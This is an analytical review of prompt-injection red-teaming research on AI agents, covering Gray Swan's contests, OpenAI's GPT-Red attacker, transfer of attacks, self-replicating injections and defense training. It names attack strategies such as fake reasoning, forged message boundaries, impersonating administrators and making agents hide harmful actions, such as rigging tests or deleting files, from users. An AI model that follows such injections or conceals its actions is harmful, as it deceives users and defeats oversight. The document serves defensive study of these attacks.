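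The defenders improved considerably. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defenders with those from Self-RedTeam and from the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains two separate models on comparisons between answers. All three methods started with the same small Qwen model. The first three columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the last shows how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model answered.

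| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| *Non-cooperative Games* | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. Though years old by 2026, they still beat Microsoft's defender about a quarter of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the defender had trained against too few kinds of attack, and they suggest adding jailbreaks in other styles from outside sources. An old collection of human-written jailbreaks could be useful even if a machine can write stronger attacks, because it contains kinds of attack that the machine had stopped generating.

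## Late 2025 to March 2026: A public contest measures what human testers find

OpenAI said little about the people it compared with its Atlas attacker, but a contest in late 2025 produced detailed data on human testers. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI models, offered prizes for hijacking agents with indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

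OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis.

### Three kinds of agent

The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task for the user, a harmful action for the attacker, and one place where an outsider could plausibly put text.

- *Tool use* (18 scenarios): the agent calls functions to handle email, shopping, medical appointments or a smart home. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
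- *Coding* (15 scenarios): the agent works on a software project. In one, the attacker wants it to rewrite a test so that the test always passes.
- *Computer use* (8 scenarios): the agent looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. In one, the user wants a single pack of coffee and the attacker wants the agent to buy a three-pack.

Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, just as the agent is about to read the outside content. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. The organizers asked companies to turn off their filters, and they ran 10 of the 13 models without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to attack. But competitors got only one injection per conversation and could not follow up.

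Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, which seems too strong. The conditions favored attackers, but the rates average over all attempts, including beginners', so a better attacker could exceed them.

### The attack had to stay hidden

Users usually read an agent's final answer and not the long log of its actions. The contest therefore required competitors to make the agent take a harmful action and then say nothing suspicious about it. Code checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on concealment, and sometimes on other criteria, such as whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. Gray Swan removed the injection from the transcript before scoring to reduce the risk that it would manipulate the judging model too.

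Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the code and two used only the language model, so a few attacks could count without passing a concealment check.

The requirement makes the headline numbers lower than the rate at which people hijacked the agents. Dziemian and colleagues also report how often a harmful action passed the second check, and dividing one figure by the other gives a rough hijacking rate:

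| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions that stayed hidden | Attempts that led to a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | about 2% |

Even the figures in the last column may be too low, because competitors could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They had little reason to submit an attack if the response revealed it. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

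Opus was the most robust model and Gemini the least. People beat Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (excluding four from a pilot round) and Gemini in all 37. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that even a 0.5% attack success rate is dangerous because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But nearly all of those inputs are harmless, so the danger depends on how many attacks the agent receives.

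Attacks on tool use succeeded most often, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Gemini was an exception, with a higher rate on computer use (16.2%) than on tool use (8.9%). The organizers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suspect these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the less realistic scenarios may have made agents look more vulnerable than they are in normal use.

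How often attacks succeeded depended more on who trained the model than on how capable it was. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but with only 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored nearly the same on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

### Prizes and the earlier contest

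Gray Swan had run a bigger contest in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models across 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. That success rate of 3.4% is almost the same as in the later contest, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the earlier contest included direct attacks as well as indirect ones and did not generally require concealment.

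In the 2025 contest, indirect injections were also much more effective than direct ones, succeeding in 27.1% of user sessions compared with 5.7%. Because these rates count sessions instead of single attempts, comparing the 27.1% with the later 3.2% does not show that agents became eight times safer within a year.

The later contest had $40,000 in prizes, or about $4.60 for each successful attack, not counting staff and the cost of running the models. Google DeepMind's automated searches had produced highly successful injections against Gemini 2.0 for less than $10 each, so human attacks were not clearly more expensive. However, the contest average combines models with very different numbers of successful attacks, from about 60 against Opus to well over a thousand against Gemini.

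Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists $171,800 in prizes for the 2025 contest. Half went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and harmful behavior, and another $25,800 went to whoever first broke a given model on every behavior in a round. A further $10,000 was for finding harmless requests that agents wrongly refused. Each person's entries for that prize had to differ meaningfully from one another, but successful attacks did not have to, so someone who found one template that worked everywhere could earn more by reusing it than by looking for a second.

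Gray Swan's general rules ban automated tools and require people to write their attacks by hand. A competitor who asked a chatbot for ideas would be difficult to catch, but the results should mostly reflect human work.

### A few people and a few ideas

The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, with one text tried on 13 models counted as 13 attempts. The other 414 people averaged between two and three successes. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, their success rate per attempt was about average and they stood out mainly for persistence. A company that wants to repeat this result probably needs a few dozen dedicated testers more than it needs a crowd.

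Attack ideas were even more concentrated among a few people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for "universal" attacks, groups of nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five main groups. The largest told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. All 63 successful attacks in this group came from one person, and they covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

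The contest's most alarming graph shows successful attacks accumulating at a roughly constant rate on every model, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. Dziemian takes this to mean that more effort always produces more successful attacks. It does, but the graph is weak evidence that people kept finding new weaknesses, because repeatedly applying an old template to new scenarios would produce the same steady line. Some of the sharp rises in the graph coincide with the discovery of widely reusable templates.

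The researchers also used language models to label the strategies in every attempt, then checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies. The average attempt combined four. The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, appeared in about 138,500 attempts. Telling the agent to keep quiet and impersonating someone with authority each appeared in more than 110,000.

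The most successful strategy was to insert fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own thoughts. Faking the boundaries between messages also worked well, especially against the GPT and Claude models. Both results fit the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that a passage's style strongly affects which speaker a model assigns it to.

But the ranking is little help in deciding what to defend against. Fake reasoning worked in 4.3% of attempts, and 24 of the 27 strategies fell between 3.0% and 4.3%. Only emotional appeals, switching languages and redefining words did clearly worse. An attack's success depended mostly on how testers executed or combined the strategies, which these labels do not capture. The best strategies also differed by setting, and only one appeared in the top three for more than one kind of agent.

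### Attacks on strong models transfer best

To measure transfer, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. They reran these 2,679 attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou, Lin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the 2025 contest. The automated attacks from GCG also fit this pattern, since they worked on a small open model and almost never on GPT-5.

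Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, but the difficulty of the scenarios could also explain the result. People beat Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, presumably the easiest ones, where any decent attack might succeed against a weaker model. A fairer test would compare attacks developed against different models within the same scenario. Competitors could also reuse a trick from one model on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had found them independently.

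Either way, the source model is a good indicator of how useful a stored attack is. An attack on Opus took about 200 attempts to find and usually worked on other models, while an attack on Qwen was easy to find and worked mainly on other weak models. A seller who counts each as one "successful injection" hides most of this difference.

Many stored attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the models where they had first worked, because a model's response varies from run to run and the contest had tried each attack only once. A dataset of attacks that "worked at least once" may therefore include many that succeeded by chance.

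### What Gray Swan published and what it kept

Gray Swan divided the results among several groups:

| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen |
| Participating AI companies | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The full contest data |
| Others, on request | A test of their model on the full benchmark |

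The benchmark is the sample of 2,679 attacks, of which 95 (3.5%) are public. Gray Swan chose those 95 because they had not worked on any model with private weights. Dziemian explains that this made them safe to publish.

The same choice makes the 95 attacks a poor test of a filter. GPT-5 and Claude already resisted them, so a developer whose filter catches all 95 still knows very little about how it would do against the 44 that beat Opus. This problem is hard to solve because the attacks that would teach outsiders the most are also the most useful to criminals. The paper does describe all 27 strategies with shortened examples, which gives defenders the general ideas without most of the working texts. The scenarios are also public, so other researchers can run their own attackers on them, as Wallace and colleagues later did with GPT-Red.

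AI companies are the ones who can fix the models, but once a company trains on an attack, that attack no longer tests whether its model resists unfamiliar ones. Dziemian says that companies receive a share of the attacks to train defenses, while the held-out part "preserves benchmark integrity for future evaluations."

Under this arrangement, OpenAI would receive the benchmark's 272 attacks on its two models and 957 on open-weight models, or 1,229 of the 2,679 (46%). The other 1,450 remain available for testing OpenAI's models. But those include the 44 attacks on Opus, which worked on each of OpenAI's models at least 44% of the time. The arrangement therefore withholds some of the attacks OpenAI most needs to train on, because they make a good test.

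The held-out attacks may also be more similar to the shared ones than they seem. The simulation template beat nine models, so a company could receive the versions that beat its own model while Gray Swan holds back near-copies that beat a competitor's. Training on the first set would raise the company's score on the second without making the model much safer against other attacks. Holding out whole strategies would give a more accurate test than dividing the attacks by target, but it would leave companies uninformed about entire kinds of attack.

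The paper does not name Google as a partner, although Google's Gemini model did worst. It is unclear whether Google received the 344 benchmark attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper does not name the makers of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen as partners either, while their American competitors receive the attacks on those models.

Government institutes have less reason to train on the data because they test models instead of selling them. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own security tests and advise on future contests. It considers contests especially useful for models that already resist known static attacks.

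Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the benchmark to AI companies, along with an automated attacker trained on strategies from its contests. The general rules allow this because anyone who enters grants Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable license to use and share the entry for any purpose. The human attacks therefore serve both as a test and as training material for an automated attacker that may replace some of the people who wrote them. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou called the data from the 2025 contest "super valuable" and pointed out that no static benchmark contained it.

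Gray Swan cannot keep everything secret, because the competitors know their own attacks. Under the 2025 rules, they had to keep those attacks private only until 30 days after the contest ended. A person who found a universal template could then post it online, where AI companies might collect it as training data.

Old attacks are more informative while they remain secret. 16% of the benchmark attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google had not trained on those attacks, the drop probably reflects a real improvement, though, as with Gemini 2.5, a new search might still find more attacks that work. If the attacks had been public, nobody could have told whether the model had improved or had memorized them.

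Because attacks become outdated, the organizers keep collecting new ones, and they planned to update the benchmark every quarter with new contests, scenarios and models. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

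## July 2026: GPT-Red outperforms human testers and trains GPT-5.6

On July 15, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write prompt injections. To compare it with human testers, OpenAI recreated Gray Swan's late-2025 contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the contest's targets. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every stored human attack from the same contest.

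GPT-Red is clearly a very strong attacker, but it may not beat people by anything like 84 to 13. The human figure probably describes a typical attack, while the contest's strength came from the number of people trying.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models, and they call this the largest documented safety training run. They mixed in ordinary tasks to keep it good at coding and following instructions. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep its skills away from real attackers.

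### What GPT-Red can see and change

If a user asks an agent to search the web, GPT-Red can replace one of the search results. If the user asks for slides, it can add or change a few minor files, such as downloaded market reports. It is not allowed to change the user's request or privileged files, such as a file of the user's standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, which a real attacker would often have to guess. It also receives a goal, such as leaking private data, running untrusted code or deleting a folder.

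GPT-Red can test an attack before committing to it. It saves a draft in a file and calls a tool that inserts the draft into the task and runs the defender, the model under attack. The tool returns what the defender did, and may also return the probability of each token in the defender's output and comments from models acting as judges. GPT-Red then edits the draft and tries again. It can also write and run programs, which lets it test many versions of an attack at once. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

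When GPT-Red stops revising or runs out of time, it submits a single attack. In training, the software ignores the earlier trial runs and runs the defender again on the submitted version, so a draft that worked once by luck may earn no reward.

OpenAI drew most of the tasks from large collections it already had for training its models to browse, handle email and calendars, call functions and write code. The software pauses one of these tasks when the agent is about to read something an outsider could have written, and GPT-Red edits that text. Whenever OpenAI adds a new kind of ordinary task, it therefore gets new red-teaming tasks with little extra work. In some tasks the attack has to be an image, and GPT-Red once produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious link on it.

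### Checking that an attack is legitimate

Programs and language models check each submitted attack against these limits, and an attack that violates them receives no reward. The limits may, for instance, require an attack to keep the format of the tool result it replaces or to stay under a certain length.

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, which required two extra checks. One rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. The other rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

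Wallace and colleagues looked at examples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate. They do describe a weakness in the grading of direct injections. One developer's rule banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code counted that as breaking the rule, although the developer may have meant emojis. Attackers often exploited such ambiguities, so whether some of the "successful" direct injections broke a rule depends on how the rule is read. An indirect injection that makes an agent send a password to a stranger is much less open to interpretation.

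### Why training against one defender was not enough

In each round of self-play, the software picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a goal. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both then learn from the result.

Wallace and colleagues observed this process in a smaller experiment with direct injections. The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered once the attacker found another. The attacker started with blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

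In early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. A learning opponent evidently doesn't always prevent mode collapse, which helps explain why the earlier jailbreak studies disagreed about variety.

Suppose one attack strategy beats a defender 60% of the time and another beats it 30% of the time. An attacker that only ever meets this defender has no reason to use the second strategy. If it also meets a defender that has learned to resist the first, it does better by finding out which defender it faces and choosing accordingly. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including ones robust to different kinds of attack.

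To check whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as evidence that the attacker tailored its strategies to each model. This evidence is indirect, because two attacks can share a strategy but differ in a detail that matters to one model. They also read many attacks and found them diverse, but did not count strategies as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam. RL-Hammer easily produced attacks that only looked different, so a count would have been useful here.

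### What the 84% and the 13% count

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI took scenarios from the contest, removed the human-written injections and had GPT-Red write its own. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. This is better than comparing success rates from unrelated tests, because both sides faced the same situations and the same target.

The human figure of 13% is hard to interpret because the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate. These measures could be the same for GPT-Red if it submitted one final attack per scenario, but they are very different for people because the contest collected many attacks on every scenario.

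The contest's results make it unlikely that people broke GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. They broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, or 35%. They probably did at least as well against GPT-5.1, an easier target, especially as they averaged about 510 attempts on each combination of model and scenario.

The 13% figure also doesn't look like the share of all human attempts that succeeded, which was 8.5% even against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model. Across all models, 12.8% of the attempts that people submitted for judging succeeded. That is close to OpenAI's figure, but the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI might also have replayed a set of stored human attacks on its own copy of the contest and averaged the results.

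Whichever it was, 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, and a crowd has many of those. If each attack had an independent 13% chance of working, then trying thirteen of them in every scenario would break

$$1 - 0.87^{13} \approx 84\%$$

of the scenarios, the same as GPT-Red. Independence is too generous an assumption, since some scenarios are much harder than others. But the contest had hundreds of attempts per scenario to work with, not thirteen.

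Part of the apparent reversal since October 2025 therefore comes from a change in what researchers counted. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if anyone in a crowd of hundreds broke it, which favored people, while OpenAI seems to have given GPT-Red the advantage by comparing its best effort with an average human attack.

### How much of the gap comes from access

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the human testers. With the same rehearsal tool as GPT-Red, it did significantly better. GPT-Red did best, and it still beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of queries. This suggests that GPT-Red's advantage over the human testers came partly from access to the target and partly from its training.

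Human contestants could also read the agent's response and revise their attacks, but they had 13 models to choose from and had to write each attack by hand, because Gray Swan's rules banned automated tools. GPT-Red could run a program that tried dozens of variants, and its tool could return token probabilities and judges' comments along with the defender's actions.

GPT-Red had probably also had more practice than the human testers against models like the target. It trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. These may have included GPT-5.1 itself, and they at least included close relatives. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but the target's typical responses may not have been. A fairer comparison, which nobody has published, would use an experienced human tester who had spent months attacking OpenAI's models and could use the same software.

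The result for GPT-5.5 without access may matter more to someone thinking of buying attacks, because a general-purpose model's first guess worked about as often as the human attacks. A developer who wants ordinary injections for testing something like GPT-5.1 can therefore generate them instead of buying them, provided the model agrees to write them. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused in the AgentDojo experiments.

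### What the comparison left out

Like the original contest, OpenAI's copy lacked the filters and other safeguards that surround a real product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates success rates. It probably does not favor either GPT-Red or the human testers much, but it means that GPT-Red would not break 84% of real applications built on GPT-5.1.

Some of the missing safeguards limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, so the company needs to limit what the worker can give away. GPT-Red's success rate measures how often attacks fool the agent, but how much harm they do then depends on these limits.

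Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is a serious limitation, since the test could not measure the ability to find them. The organizers had already chosen the application, the attacker's goal and the place for the injection, so a tester who noticed that strangers could reach an agent through some overlooked channel would have earned no credit. Ahmad and colleagues had valued human testers in 2024 mostly for discoveries of this kind.

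GPT-Red has also had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. It now seems better than most individual testers at writing an injection for a scenario that somebody else has set up. It is still unclear how it compares with a large crowd, or with an expert who chooses where to attack.

### A vending machine and ten coding tasks

The contest was a simulation, so OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system. Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

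GPT-Red got a description of Vendy and a simulation to practice on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

The attack worked on a running business that GPT-Red had not trained on, which is good evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are realistic. It is weaker evidence that they are original, because impersonating someone with authority was among the most common strategies in Gray Swan's contest. Ordinary software that verifies who sent a message would probably have stopped the attack. The simulation also closely resembled the real system, an advantage few outsiders would have. OpenAI reports no human attempt on the same goals.

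A second exercise compares trained and untrained attackers more cleanly. OpenAI set up ten scenarios in which a coding agent, Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini, could leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked all ten in three runs. Both had the same tools and could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they learned on one scenario to another.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones. GPT-Red also needed fewer tokens overall. Both attackers had access, so access cannot explain the difference. Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AutoInject, whose training mattered mostly against the more robust target. But ten scenarios and one small target model are too few to estimate the size of GPT-Red's advantage.

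### Injections that copy themselves

OpenAI published another finding on September 25, 2026, in a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) explains that these injections make an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output. If the agent puts the copy in an email and the recipient's agent reads it, the second agent might do the same, so the injection could spread much like a computer worm.

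OpenAI's examples involved email, files, code comments and Slack. In one, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file. In another, it removed a security scan from a software build script. All the examples were simulated, and each showed only one agent copying an injection, not the injection spreading through a chain of agents. OpenAI found the problem on June 27, while training GPT-5.6.

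According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the post, OpenAI's researchers gave the attacker the explicit goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The attacker then found wording that worked. So although the finding may look like the sort of new attack class that Wallace and colleagues thought people might be better at discovering, people supplied the idea for it.

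That is not all due to GPT-Red either. A similar but smaller attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini produced the email and file attacks, against a target based on the same model. GPT-5.5, running in Codex without GPT-Red's training, found the multi-step Slack attack, which also targeted GPT-5.5.

Cross writes that OpenAI published the work because this type of attack was novel, though the general idea was older. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes a self-replicating prompt that three Israeli researchers built in a laboratory and named Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* dates research on self-perpetuating injections to at least 2024. OpenAI's contribution was to show that such attacks worked against its own recent models. It has since made self-replication one of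 GPT-Red's training goals, so later models will have been exposed to these attacks before release.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's injections into the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. To keep some difficult ones for testing, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and left out the whole area of coding agents.

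The results depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stored human attacks from the contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios | under 4% |
| Stored direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out hard attacks, datasets and areas | from 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is the most informative because those tests were deliberately harder than the training or different from it. Defense rates ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, GPT-5.6 was far from immune to strong attacks it had not seen.

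The largest reported improvement was in resisting attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, which Wallace and colleagues describe as novel at the time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently, and contestants were already using fake reasoning with some success in late 2025. GPT-Red may well have found the class without help, but its contribution beyond what people had found was a large supply of working examples for training.

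According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. The 0.05% is lower than the 4.1% in the table probably because it comes from a broader and easier set of attacks.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate on the contest can't be compared directly with the figure of under 4% after training, which is an average over attempts and could be low even if many scenarios were broken. Universal TAP, for instance, broke nearly a third of the AgentDojo task pairs on GPT-5 although few of its attempts worked. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it was tested against a familiar attacker. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 had the same limitation. An attacker newly trained against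 GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

Other changes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI had also used weaker versions of GPT-Red on the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The best evidence that the attacker matters comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller model. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three opponents: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out direct injections, and did so fastest.

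A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more or doing less. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this on general abilities and on tasks designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. According to the announcement, normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the scores. The claim is plausible because defenders earned rewards in training for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting attacks. In the examples Wallace and colleagues print, GPT-5.6 typically recognizes the injection and continues the user's task.

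That is plausible, but Self-RedTeam's training also penalized refusals, and its defender still ended up answering fewer harmless requests. A customer choosing a model for an email agent would need measurements of GPT-5.6 itself.

### Why a perfect score on human attacks proves little

GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the contest dataset. If OpenAI's next model does the same, the dataset cannot show which of the two is safer. The test is now saturated. The model trained by Guo and colleagues similarly saturated the internal test. In its announcement, OpenAI lists the saturation of common tests among its reasons for building GPT-Red.

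A perfect score does allow a limited statistical conclusion. Suppose a dataset contained 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeded. If the true success rate were 0.3%, a clean result would still happen about 5% of the time:

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%.$$

A tester could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.3%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source. Many of the real attacks are near-copies of one another, so even that conclusion would need a larger set. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks that someone writes later, after studying GPT-5.6.

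In other tests of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red still succeeded in up to 4% of its attempts on the same contest scenarios, and the strongest held-out attacks succeeded much more often. The contestants had chosen injections that worked on the models of late 2025, and many of these relied on weaknesses that OpenAI has since reduced, such as the confusion over fake reasoning. An attacker who can query GPT-5.6 can choose injections that exploit its remaining weaknesses.

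Machine-written attacks also go out of date. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT-5, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. A saturated human dataset is therefore not evidence that people write worse attacks than machines. It can still show that a new model has become vulnerable to old attacks, but it can no longer measure progress among models that resist all of them. To replace the dataset, Gray Swan has to recruit people and run another contest, whereas OpenAI can run GPT-Red against a new model as soon as the model exists.

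## November 2026: A larger set of attacks gives a weaker defense

The automated attacker that finds the most working injections may not supply the best training data for a defense. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues had two automated attackers collect injections, trained agents on each collection, and then attacked the agents in new ways. In three of four setups, the attacker that had found more injections produced the weaker defense, though the gap was large in only one of them.

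### Two collections, four setups

The attackers were RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained with reinforcement learning. They attacked two small models on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The researchers kept every injection that worked.

| Target | Attacker | Tasks broken at least once | Attacks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 |
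| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 |

They then trained each model in two ways on the attacks collected against it. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the attacked task and is rewarded only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the attacker's.

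The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and the genetic search that Nasr and colleagues had used against the twelve defenses, each made about 250 attempts per task. The figures below show the result of the most successful of the three attacks against each agent.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
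|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B is the exception, where PISmith's larger set gave the slightly better defense.

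### How much 40 tasks can show

"Three of four" is weak evidence. Apart from the first row, the gaps are one or two tasks, and a fair coin lands the same chosen way at least three times in four throws 31% of the time. So the claim mostly rests on 19 against 11. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.21,$$

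which just includes zero.

The two results are not really independent, because both agents faced the same 40 tasks. The comparison depends on how many tasks broke one agent and not the other. If the 11 tasks were all among the 19, eight tasks broke only one agent and all eight favored RL-Hammer's set, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If the two lists had no task in common, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would happen by luck about 20% of the time. He and colleagues do not report the overlap, so the evidence could be fairly strong or quite weak.

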